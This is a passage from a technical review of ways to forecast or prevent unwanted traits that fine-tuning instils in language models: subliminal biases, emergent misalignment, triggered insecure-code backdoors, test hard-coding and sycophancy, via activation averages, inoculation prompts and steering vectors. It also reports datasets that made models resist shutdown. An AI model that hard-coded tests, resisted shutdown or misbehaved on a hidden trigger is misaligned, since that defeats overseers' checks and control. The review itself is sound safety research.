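| Qwen3-14B | Reagan bias | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | UK bias | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Panda bias | 1.6 | 23.2 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | New York bias | 15.2 | 38.6 | 17.4 |
| Gemma-3-12b | Panda bias | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-3-12b | New York bias | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
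| Qwen3-14B | Instructions on safety topics | 40.75 | 47.25 | 41.85 |
| Qwen3-14B | Instructions on other topics | 40.75 | 52.10 | 44.85 |
| Qwen3-14B | Secure code | 40.75 | 45.05 | 47.85 |
| Qwen3-14B | Insecure code | 40.75 | 44.85 | 45.40 |

The panda and UK forecasts for Qwen3-14B are good. MDF got the direction of change right in 10 of the 12 cases, but always predicting a rise in the rate would have been right in 11.

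The forecasts of size are weaker. On Qwen2.5-32B, MDF predicted similar rises for the two biases, slightly larger for New York, but the panda rate rose by 61.8 points and the New York rate by 2.2. Over the eight bias datasets, the correlation between predicted and actual changes is 0.38, which could easily be chance with so few cases. The Gemma results are little evidence either way, because training changed that model's bias rates by less than two points. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) similarly found subliminal learning nearly absent in one of the three open models it tested.

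The largest error is for New York on Qwen3-14B, where the forecast was 83.0% and the rate after training was 3.4%. The logit lens had detected the New York signal in this model, so the signal can be present in the data without determining the outcome. Training on ordinary data without the bias also cut the rate, to 0.8%, so the bias didn't cause most of the fall. For this model, Wang and colleagues also count places mentioned in its reasoning before the answer. Training on short answers may have shortened that reasoning and so reduced the number of cities mentioned, but they didn't test this and leave the anomaly to future work.

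The ordinary datasets provide the best evidence for MDF. Each of the four biases had a matching dataset without the bias, and on Qwen3-14B MDF forecast no notable change for any of these. As a warning system, MDF was right about seven of the eight datasets. It flagged all four biased ones, three of which did raise the rate, and none of the ordinary ones, which didn't raise it. This result depends on a threshold, since Wang and colleagues count any change below it as no change. They set the threshold separately for each model and task and don't give its value, so another team couldn't be sure of reproducing the warnings.

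The safety results are harder to interpret because the changes are small. With 200 prompts and ten answers to each, the standard error of a rate is at least 1.1 points, so the rise from 40.75% to 41.85% after training on safety topics may be noise. MDF ranked the two instruction datasets correctly against each other, and did the same for the two code datasets. But it forecast that both instruction datasets would do more harm than both code datasets, and in the trained models both code datasets did more harm. A developer who used the forecasts to pick the safest of the four would have chosen the insecure code.

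The tests with negative α are also a warning sign. For the safety-topic dataset, adding the average at α = 2 raised the rate of harmful answers to 47.25%, but subtracting it at α = −2 also raised it, to 48.00%. If the vector represented what the dataset teaches, subtracting it should have had the opposite effect. It seems more likely that any moderate push in either direction along the vector disrupts the model's refusals. The dataset on other topics didn't show this pattern.

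Wang and colleagues compared MDF with three simpler methods. A keyword search found nothing in the biased datasets, and neither did GPT-4o, even with a prompt that explained subliminal learning and named the bias to look for. Injecting random features lowered the rates instead of raising them, but this is a weak comparison because random features may simply break the model. A better one would be to inject the average from the wrong dataset, such as the panda data's average when asking about Reagan.

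### What a forecast costs

MDF uses about 20% of the GPU time that fine-tuning does. The measured times on one A100, a data-centre GPU, were as follows.

| Model and dataset | Fine-tuning (seconds) | MDF (seconds) | MDF as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, panda | 2,519 | 449 | 18% |
| Qwen3-14B, New York | 1,708 | 459 | 27% |
| Gemma-3-12b, panda | 7,371 | 708 | 10% |
| Gemma-3-12b, New York | 5,643 | 657 | 12% |

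The MDF times for the two datasets are nearly equal on each model, which suggests that most of the time is spent answering the test questions rather than reading the data. The answering time grows with each value of α the tester tries. If 459 seconds covers only one value, trying four on the New York dataset takes longer than training on it. MDF would save more time on a dataset that takes days to train on, since the test questions stay the same.

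### Behaviours nobody thought to test

MDF requires the tester to know what to ask. *Where do LLM values come from*, a study of how training data changes a model's values, raises this objection, noting that injecting a dataset's average activation reveals a preference for an animal only if someone asks about animals. Wang and colleagues tested each biased dataset for the bias they had planted in it, but a developer with an unfamiliar dataset would not know which bias to test for.

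Training on a dataset can cause side effects that have little to do with its subject. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, mention a business-skills dataset that was found, after deployment, to have made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. They also built 6,575 small datasets that look fairly ordinary but each cause one of eight odd behaviours. One consists of everyday questions, and a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

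Most of these datasets cause more than one behaviour. In a sample of 64, the researchers had designed eight to make a model resist being shut down, but 67% of the sample had that effect. A tester who checked only the intended behaviour would have missed this. Ye and colleagues think that fine-tuning makes the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which the original model often avoids. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) likewise reports that data carrying one trait can shift others, in patterns that tests of the original trait don't detect.

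A tester could run a standard set of tests on every dataset, computing the average activation once and reusing it for each test, but would still miss anything the set doesn't cover. The benchmark of Chen and colleagues, for instance, covers 16 kinds of failure. At about 450 seconds each, 16 tests would take 7,200 seconds, nearly three times as long as the panda training run, though a trained model would also need testing on all 16. If each test wrongly flags a harmless dataset 5% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%.

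*Where do LLM values come from* uses a much longer list of 265 values and drops the injection. It represents each value as a direction, measures how far the dataset's average activation points along it, and ranks the values by the result. The predicted ranking usually correlated positively with the actual changes after training. Much of that success may come from changes in how likely the model is to refuse requests, since many of the values rise and fall with that likelihood. The study ranks values instead of relying on any single score because a value's direction may have a large generic part that almost any dataset would match, the same problem g causes for MDF.

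Other researchers try to avoid needing the list. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* looks for the behaviours that a preference dataset will amplify or suppress and traces them back to the examples responsible. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) aims to discover subliminal traits without supervision. A tester could also adapt MDF by injecting the average, asking the model for open-ended text and having a second model look for anything odd. Minder and colleagues did something similar with the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original. It worked well, but that difference can only be computed after training. A dataset's average contains much more that is unrelated to what the model will learn, so odd text would be harder to interpret.

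### What an average leaves out

MDF's forecast doesn't depend on the order of the training examples, because it uses their average activation. But a model trained on insecure code at the end of training may turn out differently from one trained on it at the start.

Averaging also dilutes rare examples. Suppose 990 examples have the activation (2, 0) and ten have (2, 5), where the second number represents a harmful trait. The average is (2, 0.05). The tester would need α = 20 to push the model one unit in the harmful direction, which would also push it 40 units in the first direction. Training can do better because each rare example has its own loss, which the model can lower by learning what is special about that example. All the examples in Wang and colleagues' biased datasets came from a biased source, and they acknowledge that a mixture of biased and ordinary data would be harder. Their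 finding that four examples were enough is also not very reassuring, because four examples drawn from the mixture above would include a harmful one only about 4% of the time.

Behaviour that depends on context can disappear entirely. Imagine one dataset that teaches a model to cheat when the prompt is in French and be honest when it is in English, and another that teaches the reverse. If each activation were the sum of a part for the language and a part for the conduct, the two averages would be

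½(French + cheating) + ½(English + honest)

and

½(French + honest) + ½(English + cheating),

which are equal. Real activations aren't exact sums, so some difference may survive, but the average throws away most of the information about which conduct goes with which language. A constant vector can produce behaviour that depends on a trigger, as the trained vector for risky choices in the previous section did. The difficulty is that averaging the data isn't a good way to find that vector.

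Even a simple learned preference can depend on the prompt, but MDF adds the same vector whatever the prompt is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) tested a student's learned preference for an animal by switching on parts of its trained LoRA at chosen tokens. Switching the LoRA on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, in the MLPs of the first half of the layers, restored the preference. Switching it on everywhere except there removed the preference.

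The average also doesn't measure how consistently the examples push in one direction. *Where do LLM values come from* tested this by sorting chat data by its likely effect on the model's values. Training on only the safer half made the model safer than training on all of it, which supports the use of averages. But training on only the half that opposed the overall trend produced changes that were smaller and harder to predict. Another test swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 16,000 preference pairs. The swapped data, which favoured refusals, changed the model more than the original data had. A forecast based on the average difference would have predicted equal and opposite effects, because the swap exactly reverses that average. The model was already fairly safe, and it was apparently easier to make it safer still than to make it less safe.

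The starting model also matters because if it already gives every response in a dataset with near certainty, its loss is close to zero and training will barely change it. MDF would still inject the dataset's average activation, so it could forecast a change that training won't produce. For supervised fine-tuning, *Where do LLM values come from* addresses this by comparing the dataset's responses with the model's own, which removes what the model already does. Another option is to use the gradient, which is the direction in which training would push the model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) examines both gradients and activations for signs of a hidden trait before fine-tuning.

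## Choosing a training prompt by how strongly it elicits the unwanted behaviour

A developer may have to train on a dataset that they know will teach something unwanted, because it also teaches something useful. Inoculation prompting suits this situation because it leaves the responses unchanged and only adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. Wichers and colleagues put the request in the user's message rather than in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), because in early experiments this did less harm to the ability they wanted to train.

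### Why asking for a behaviour can keep a model from learning it

Fine-tuning makes the training responses more probable, and it generally changes the weights most when those responses were initially improbable. A hard-coded answer is improbable after an ordinary request for a Python function, so training on it changes the model a lot, and much of the change carries over to other prompts. The same answer is already fairly probable after a request to hard-code, so training on it changes the model less, and the model can learn to give such answers only when they are requested.

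In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested whether a training prompt limits the spread of a behaviour because it elicits that behaviour. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Then they trained it further on German answers and checked which language it used as Bob. When the prompt in this second stage was "You are a helpful assistant", the model switched to German as Bob. When the prompt was "You are Alice", it kept answering in Spanish as Bob, just as it did when the prompt explicitly asked for German. But when they skipped the first stage, "You are Alice" no longer stopped German from spreading. The wording was the same in both cases, so the protection must have come from what the prompt made the model do. In a similar experiment with Spanish and capital letters, the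 name linked to Spanish worked about as well as an explicit instruction, but the name linked to capitals worked less well.

### A straight-line model of the effect

Wichers and colleagues sketch a mathematical model in an appendix. Let b₀ be how often the untrained model shows the behaviour with a neutral prompt, b_s how often it does so with inoculation prompt s (the prompt's elicitation strength), and b* how often the behaviour appears in the training data.

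They assume that training succeeds completely. With the inoculation prompt in place, the rate therefore rises from b_s to b*. They then assume that a fraction k of this rise carries over to the neutral prompt. The trained model's rate with the neutral prompt is then

a₀ = b₀ + k(b* − b_s).

Suppose the untrained model cheats on 5% of exercises, the training data cheats on all of them, and k is 1. Without an inoculation prompt, the trained model always cheats. Training with a prompt that elicits cheating 20% of the time lowers the predicted cheating rate to 5 + (100 − 20) = 85%, and a prompt that elicits it 80% of the time lowers it to 5 + (100 − 80) = 25%. If k is the same for every prompt, the prompt with the highest elicitation rate, b_s, always gives the lowest cheating rate after training, a₀, and the developer can measure b_s without training anything.

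The same equation applies to the trait the developer wants to keep, except that a large rise is good. The ideal prompt elicits a lot of the unwanted trait and none of the wanted one. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were both playful and brief. When the training prompt asked for a brief response, the model learned nearly as much playfulness as it did without inoculation, and almost none of the brevity. They also trained it on responses that were empathetic and playful, with a prompt that asked for playfulness. This kept the model from becoming playful, but it also kept it from becoming empathetic, because playful responses tend to be empathetic too.

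In these experiments, k was close to 1 for eight traits and four combinations of data and prompt, and somewhat lower where the effects were large. These results support the model well, though they cover only one language model and one-word style requests. A developer can't measure k before training, and if it varies between prompts, ranking them by b_s can give the wrong order.

### The selection rule and its scores

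The selection rule is to train with the candidate prompt that most strongly elicits the unwanted behaviour. Wichers and colleagues tested this rule by training with all their candidates and correlating elicitation strength with the training results.

| Unwanted behaviour | Model | Training data | Prompts | Runs per prompt | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding answers to tests | Mixtral Instruct | Python exercises, all with hard-coded solutions | about 10 | probably 1 | 0.57 | −0.09 to 0.88 |
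| Agreeing with wrong answers | Gemma 2B Instruct | 1,000 greatest-common-divisor problems where the user is right | about 21 | at least 5 | 0.57 | 0.18 to 0.80 |
| Relying on a spurious correlation | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Restaurant reviews that score high only if they mention ambiance | about 9 | at least 10 | 0.90 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Writing toxic replies | Qwen 2 7B base | 24,000 persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | about 9 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.05 to 0.93 |

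(The prompt counts come from the paper's lists of prompts. The intervals use the standard approximation for a correlation and treat the prompts as independent.)

All four correlations are positive, which is encouraging, but each is based on few prompts, and the Mixtral interval includes zero. Many of the prompts are near-copies, such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" and "Act as if the above solution is correct", so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of distinct prompts would.

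If elicitation strength and training results both followed bell curves with a true correlation of 0.57, the three prompts out of ten with the highest elicitation strength would give training results about 0.6 standard deviations better, on average, than three chosen at random. If the true correlation were at the low end of the Mixtral interval, their results would be slightly worse than those of a random three.

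Another problem is that the published correlations don't isolate how well elicitation ranks real requests for bad behaviour. Wichers and colleagues also included neutral and unrelated instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#". Suppose four unrelated prompts elicit no cheating and prevent no harm, while four real requests elicit cheating 40%, 40%, 60% and 60% of the time and prevent 60%, 80%, 60% and 80% of the harm. The correlation is 0.94 over all eight prompts but zero among the four real requests. A developer can see without a test that an instruction about C# is a poor request for cheating, but ranking the real requests is difficult. There is some evidence that the ranking works for the toxic replies, where a request for "a very mean and disrespectful response" inoculated better than a milder request for a harassing one.

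The measure of success also varied. For Mixtral it was the share of exercises the trained model solved correctly, which could reflect both less cheating and better programming. For the reviews it was accuracy on a test set where the link between ambiance and high scores was reversed. For sycophancy and toxicity it was only how little of the bad behaviour remained, so a prompt that stopped the model from learning anything could score well.

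### Strong prompts that inoculate poorly

In the sycophancy setting, every prompt that elicited no more agreement than the baseline also failed as an inoculation prompt. The rule was most useful for discarding these prompts, which would have avoided their training runs without losing a good candidate. It was much less useful for choosing among the remaining prompts. Three of them elicited a lot of sycophancy but inoculated poorly, and Wichers and colleagues report that prompts with similar elicitation rates could perform very differently. One prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

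Some of the failed prompts asked for something slightly different from the behaviour being measured. Seven of them told the model to praise the user or gush. Inoculating with these prompts reduced how much the model praised users who were wrong, but mostly didn't stop it from agreeing with them. A developer therefore has to measure how strongly a prompt elicits the exact behaviour that matters, even when that behaviour usually occurs together with another.

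An independent test was less favourable to the rule. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the greatest-common-divisor task to block shortcuts and trained with 16 prompts in each of two positions, four times each. Elicitation strength only weakly predicted how well a prompt would work, and gave a rough indication of which position was better. Placing the prompt after the user's message cut agreement with wrong answers by 20.9 percentage points on average, and by as much as 55.3 points for a single prompt. But the models genuinely corrected the user less than 0.6% of the time in every condition. Instead, they refused, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's wrong answer. A score that measures only the fall in agreement would count these responses as successes.

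Small differences in wording matter for emergent misalignment too, as Tan and colleagues found with "malicious" and "evil". Few people would guess which word has the stronger effect, so a developer has to test prompts, and testing one wording of an idea isn't enough to reject it.

A prompt that strongly elicits the unwanted behaviour can also be wrong for the data, because the prompt has to make the behaviour likely on the examples that show it and unlikely on the rest. Tan and colleagues built a dataset with 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a trigger phrase in the prompt, and 6,000 examples of secure code without one. A model trained on it misbehaves when it sees the trigger. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training did little to prevent this. A prompt that asked for malice only when the user's message contained an unusual token worked well, even though it didn't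 name the trigger. The unconditional prompt would presumably elicit more misbehaviour on ordinary questions, so selecting by elicitation strength would favour it. But half the training examples are harmless, and a model told to be malicious has to learn to ignore the instruction to predict them.

### Prompts that elicit nothing and still work

The rule failed completely in the one setting where all of Wichers and colleagues' prompts tied at zero, which was Qwen 2 7B base trained on hard-coded Python solutions. All four inoculation prompts still beat ordinary training followed by a safety instruction at test time, and two of them left the model better than it started, even though every training example was a hack.

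Their explanation is that a base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, doesn't act on the request. This can't be the full explanation, because the toxic-reply experiments used the same base model, and there the prompts elicited enough of the behaviour to give a correlation of 0.69. Perhaps a base model can produce a rude reply on request because its training data contained many of them, but contained few functions written to pass a single test. It is safer to check whether the scores vary than to assume from the kind of model that they will.

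The problem was milder for Mixtral. One of its candidate prompts contained an example of a hacked solution instead of an instruction. This prompt elicited no hacking, so the rule would have rejected it, but it did well in training.

A score of zero was a better guide in three settings that *Inoculation Adapters* chose because prompts couldn't elicit the unwanted trait. In one, the data taught a model to write in a cipher it didn't know. In another, the trait was hate speech, which the model refused to produce. The third used a base model that followed instructions unreliably. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in all three. Methods that induce the trait by other means did better. Adding a set of weights trained to show the trait was effective in all three settings, and steering towards the trait during training was effective in two.

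Counting behaviours is a crude way to measure a prompt's effect. Suppose a prompt raises the probability of a hacked solution from one in a billion to one in a million. A developer who samples a few hundred responses will see no hacks with or without the prompt, although the solution has become a thousand times more likely. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) defines a score that would detect this, the gain in log-probability of a training response y to request x:

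A(x, y) = log π₀(y | x, with the inoculation prompt) − log π₀(y | x, with a neutral prompt),

where π₀ is the untrained model. In the example, A is the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. Computing it takes a forward pass for each prompt and response, with no sampling and no classifier to decide what counts as a hack. It also uses the training data itself, so it would penalise an unconditional request for malice on the examples of secure code. Wichers and colleagues didn't compute this score for their prompts, so whether it would have ranked the Qwen prompts correctly is unknown.

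Other prompts work even though they don't ask for the behaviour. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, a model learned a preference for owls from number sequences. The training prompt "You love owls" prevented this, as did one that told the model to hate owls, but one that told it to love birds didn't. A prompt about hating owls should make a model less likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, so ranking the prompts by elicitation strength would put it last. Tan and colleagues suspect that training had made the word "owl" more prominent, and that any prompt mentioning owls accounts for that prominence.

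*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) found that irrelevant training prompts can suppress traits. The paper repeated or extended seven inoculation experiments and included training prompts such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." These prompts elicited none of the traits from the untrained model, but in most of the experiments at least one of them weakened some of the traits that training taught. This happens because a model can tie anything it learns to a fixed pattern in its training prompts, whatever the pattern means, and then show less of the trait when the pattern is missing.

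In the straight-line model, this corresponds to a small k. A prompt stating a fact about Venus leaves the model's cheating rate at 5%. If k is 0.2, a model trained with that prompt cheats 5 + 0.2 × (100 − 5) = 24% of the time, slightly less than after training with k = 1 and the prompt that elicited 80% cheating. But if the small k also applies to Python, only a fifth of the improvement in Python carries over.

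Riché and Warncke also re-tested the selection rule and judged elicitation strength a good heuristic that can't explain all their results. They used one training run per condition and fairly weak models, so individual comparisons are uncertain. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* provides separate evidence that eliciting the trait helps. It tested prompts of three strengths on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The strong prompts cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that elicited the trait reduced it more than placebo prompts did. Some protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time, which wouldn't be expected if the protection came only from patterns missing at test time.

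### What the strongest prompt can cost

Choosing the prompt with the highest elicitation strength can also prevent the model from learning wanted behaviour. If a prompt makes the untrained model produce almost exactly the training responses, the model learns almost nothing from them. Riché and Warncke suspect this happened with a prompt asking for code that passes only the given test, since that describes everything a dataset of hacked solutions teaches. In their version of the experiment, the prompt also kept the model from learning the trait they wanted. A team that wants better Python should therefore check that the prompt doesn't already elicit all of the useful behaviour in the training data.

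They tried to recover wanted traits by using thousands of rephrasings of the inoculation prompt instead of one, so that the model had no fixed pattern to tie its learning to. When the training data was both poetic and sceptical, this recovered the poetry without the scepticism. In most other experiments, it also recovered some of the unwanted trait. So a set of rephrasings can give a different result from a single prompt even when they all elicit the behaviour about equally, and scoring each wording separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

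The prompts on the remaining examples also matter. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly et al., 2026) studied datasets in which 5% of the examples showed only the wanted trait. One comparison kept the examples and the inoculation prompt the same but gave the clean 5% a variety of prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait. Averaged over six pairs of traits, the models kept more of the wanted trait and showed less of the unwanted one under prompts that didn't request it. The inoculation prompt's elicitation strength was the same in both conditions, so it couldn't have predicted the difference.

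The elicitation measurement also describes the model only at the start of training. In preliminary experiments on hacking and toxicity, Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation may become less effective over longer runs, perhaps because training overrides the model's original understanding of the prompt. They tested the rule only for supervised fine-tuning, where the responses are fixed. *Inoculation Adapters* notes that in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers, a prompt that strongly elicits cheating can also produce more cheating for training to reward.

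### Predicting which prompts bring the behaviour back

A model that rarely misbehaves with a neutral prompt may still misbehave with other prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) inoculated models against data that makes them identify as Hitler. One of their training prompts told the model to answer personal questions as a famous person from the twentieth century might. Without a system prompt, none of the models trained this way identified as Hitler, and 2% of their answers to a set of general questions were misaligned, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation. With the training prompt, the models identified as Hitler 90% of the time, and some other prompts raised the rate of misaligned answers to 13%. The results were substantially different for an inoculation prompt about adopting unexpected characters in roleplay, where even a request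 to adopt a helpful, honest and harmless character increased misalignment.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for a way to predict which prompts will bring back the unwanted behaviour after inoculation prompting. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on five datasets of harmful advice, using "You are a malicious, evil assistant" as the inoculation prompt. After training, the smaller models gave misaligned answers an average of 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt restored. The rates for other prompts fell in between.

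For each test prompt, Kwon and colleagues recorded the trained model's activation at the last token before its answer and computed its cosine similarity to the average activation on the inoculated training examples. They compared this with a text-embedding model's measure of how similar the test and training prompts are in meaning. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings instead of values, between each measure and how strongly a prompt brought the behaviour back. In the capital-letters experiment, the models were trained on text in capitals with a prompt asking for capitals.

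| Behaviour | Model size | Activation similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Emergent misalignment | 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity probably did badly on capital letters because some test prompts told the model not to use them. These prompts resemble the inoculation prompt in wording and subject but give the opposite instruction, and the model's activations seem to reflect the difference.

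The activation measure had an advantage in this comparison because Kwon and colleagues chose the layer where it correlated best with the behaviour. They also describe the result as correlational. They didn't change the activations to see whether the behaviour would change too, so the similarity may accompany the behaviour without causing it.

The measure uses activations from the trained model, so it comes too late to help choose a training prompt. It could still help a developer decide which prompts to test before releasing that model. Calculating the same similarities on the untrained model would take little compute. If they gave a similar ranking, a developer could use them to compare inoculation prompts by how many ordinary requests fall close to each. Kwon and colleagues don't report trying this.

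## Choosing a direction to add or remove during training

An inoculation prompt makes the model show the unwanted behaviour during training, and a steering vector can do the same without a prompt. A developer who uses a vector has to choose a direction and decide whether to add or remove it. Both adding and removing a direction can keep a model from learning something unwanted.

### Two opposite methods

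Preventative steering adds a vector for the unwanted trait to the activations throughout training, and the developer removes it when training ends. As with inoculation prompting, the reasoning is that the vector already supplies the trait, so the weights don't need to change as much to produce it.

*Inoculation Adapters* describes how to find v. A second language model writes five pairs of system prompts, one asking for the trait and one for its opposite, along with 50 questions likely to bring the trait out. The untrained model answers each question ten times under each prompt. A judge (another model that scores answers) keeps the pairs of answers in which both make sense and only the answer to the trait prompt shows the trait. For each pair of prompts, subtracting the average activation of the opposite answers from that of the trait answers gives a vector, and v is the mean of the five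 vectors. The standard recipe therefore includes an elicitation test, because it yields no vector unless the prompts bring out the trait.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) instead removes the part of each activation that lies along the direction throughout training. The aim is for the model to learn the task without using the concept. To find directions, researchers compare activations before and after an ordinary fine-tuning run and extract the main directions of change. Then a person or a language model reads the text that activates each direction most and picks the directions that represent the unwanted concept. In this form, CAFT needs one complete training run before the run it is supposed to improve.

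### Why the sign can flip

Testing a vector at inference shows whether it gives the untrained model more or less of the trait. Its effect through training can have the opposite sign, and an example with a single number shows why. Let x be the activation along a cheating direction. It starts at 0, and the training data fit best at 1. Steering adds s, so the loss is

(x + s − 1)².

Training moves x to 1 − s, where the loss is zero, and x stays there when the developer removes the steering. If the developer trains without steering, x ends at 1. With s = 0.8, the untrained model cheats more (0.8 instead of 0), but the trained model ends at only 0.2. With s = −0.5, the untrained model cheats less, but the trained model ends at 1.5, which is worse than training without steering. With s = 1.5, x ends at −0.5, below where it started.

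At the start of training, then, the data push x up if s is below 1 and down if s is above 1. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured this push in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a dataset of malicious advice. For each token, they computed the cosine similarity between an "evil" vector and the direction in which training would move the activation. The average was 0.012 without steering, a push towards evil, and −0.021 with the vector added at strength 2, a push away from it. Training without steering moved the model's activations towards evil, and training with steering moved them away from it, as measured with the vector removed.

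They also forced the sign of the push along the vector directly, without steering, for one pass through the data. Ordinary training gave an evil score of 90.0 out of 100, while forcing the push to always point away from evil gave 0.5. Forcing it to point towards evil while training on harmless data raised the score from 0 to 97.7. These results confirm that the sign matters, although the interventions damaged the models if they went on for longer.

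The one-number example differs from real training in other ways. In the example, the dose with the lowest initial loss also keeps x at its starting value. Grant and colleagues found the lowest loss at a dose of 0.75, but training at a dose of 1 still produced an evil score of 63.3. The score was 33.3 at a dose of 2 and 2.8 at a dose of 9. Higher doses also interfered with useful learning. When the malicious advice was all in capitals, models trained without steering wrote 99.4% of their text in capitals, compared with 50.8% for models trained at a dose of 2.

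### Testing the same vector both ways

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) used the same vectors at inference and in training. They subtracted each vector from the original model at inference, and added it while fine-tuning the model on data that showed the trait (preventative steering). At the highest dose, subtraction brought the trait below 6% in all six combinations of model and trait. Fine-tuning without steering produced rates of 89–100%, and preventative steering at the highest dose reduced them to the rates below.

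| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

A developer relying on the inference results would have expected success in every case, and couldn't have told which would work best or worst in training. One warning sign was that subtracting the hallucination vector, which did worst in training, made Llama's answers much less coherent. But this is one case, and each figure comes from a single run.

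The comparison also puts training at a disadvantage relative to inference, because the original models showed the traits only 4–34% of the time. And subtracting a vector tests whether it can suppress a trait, while preventative steering needs a vector that induces it. Adding the vector to the untrained model would be a closer test, but Tang and colleagues didn't include that condition in their comparison.

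Preventative steering had side effects too. Adding the hallucination vector during training cut the success rate of harmful requests from 61.0% to 22.0% on Llama and from 91.2% to 6.3% on the larger Qwen model, a much bigger change than in hallucination itself. Tang and colleagues think much of this drop may come from counteracting damage that the hallucination data did to the models' refusals. The sycophancy vector slightly raised the success rate on Llama, from 8.2% to 11.9%. They didn't measure refusals under inference-time steering, so it's unclear whether an earlier test would have revealed any of these side effects.

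A vector that helps in one kind of training can also undermine another. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice. Adding an "evil" vector during training reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6% on average. On three of the four datasets, it also kept the model from learning much of the narrow behaviour in the data, which is a problem if that behaviour stands in for something the developer wants.

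They then used GRPO to train a smaller model on school mathematics. Ordinary GRPO raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%, but accuracy stayed at 66.0% with the vector at strength 1 and fell to 38.3% at strength 5. With an inoculation prompt instead of the vector, accuracy reached 91.0%. The vector probably interfered because in reinforcement learning the steered model writes the answers it learns from, so any damage from steering reaches the training data. A developer could check for this damage before training by measuring how well the model does the task with the vector added.

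### Forecasting from the gradient

Grant and colleagues suggest using their measurement of the push as a test before training. The developer adds the vector to the untrained model, runs it on some of the training data and computes the gradient without updating any weights. If the data now push the model away from the trait, preventative steering should work. Each measurement used 200 training examples, about 1.4% of the number processed in a full training run (three passes through 4,681 examples).

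The table compares this rule with the outcomes. The last two columns give the trait score after training without and with steering.

| Model | Data | Vector | Strength | Push with vector added | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Evil | Evil | 2 | Away | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Evil | Sycophancy | 5 | Towards | 91.7 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | Sycophancy | 2 | Away | 94.2 | 37.1 |
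| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | Evil | 5 | Away | 94.1 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | Hallucination | 9 | Away | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answers in Spanish | Spanish | 2 | Towards | 79.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Pirate speech | Pirate speech | 3 | Away | 95.2 | 2.5 |

The rule is right in five of these seven cases. The second and fourth rows are the most impressive, because few people would guess that an evil vector protects against sycophancy but a sycophancy vector doesn't protect against evil. The two misses are hallucination, where the push reversed strongly but steering achieved little, and Spanish, where the push barely changed but steering worked perfectly. The Spanish miss depends on the strength used, since at 1.5 and 3 the data did push away from Spanish.

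An eighth case is harder to score. On Qwen3-4B, the hallucination data already pushed away from hallucination without steering, and steering failed (99.2 without it, 98.5 with it). Grant and colleagues treat this as a failure the measurement predicted. But on Qwen2.5-7B, the sycophancy data also pushed slightly away from sycophancy without steering, and steering worked there.

How much a method changed the push didn't indicate how well it would protect the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, inoculation prompting changed the push less than steering did but left an evil score of 0.9, compared with 55.8 for steering. The size of the change was somewhat more useful for comparing prompts. Across nine single prompts for sycophancy, its rank correlation with the final trait score was 0.65, similar to the correlations for elicitation strength, though with so few prompts it narrowly missed statistical significance.

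### What removing a direction has achieved

*Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) tested CAFT on two tasks, using directions found with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, most of them inactive at any one time. In the first task, the training data contained a spurious link with gender. CAFT completely stopped the model from relying on the link, so the model did well on data without it. In the second, the model saw two multiple-choice questions at once and had to learn to answer only the intended one. CAFT succeeded in 10 of 16 versions of this task, well above the other methods tested, but a developer with a new version and no other information should expect it to fail more than a third of the time.

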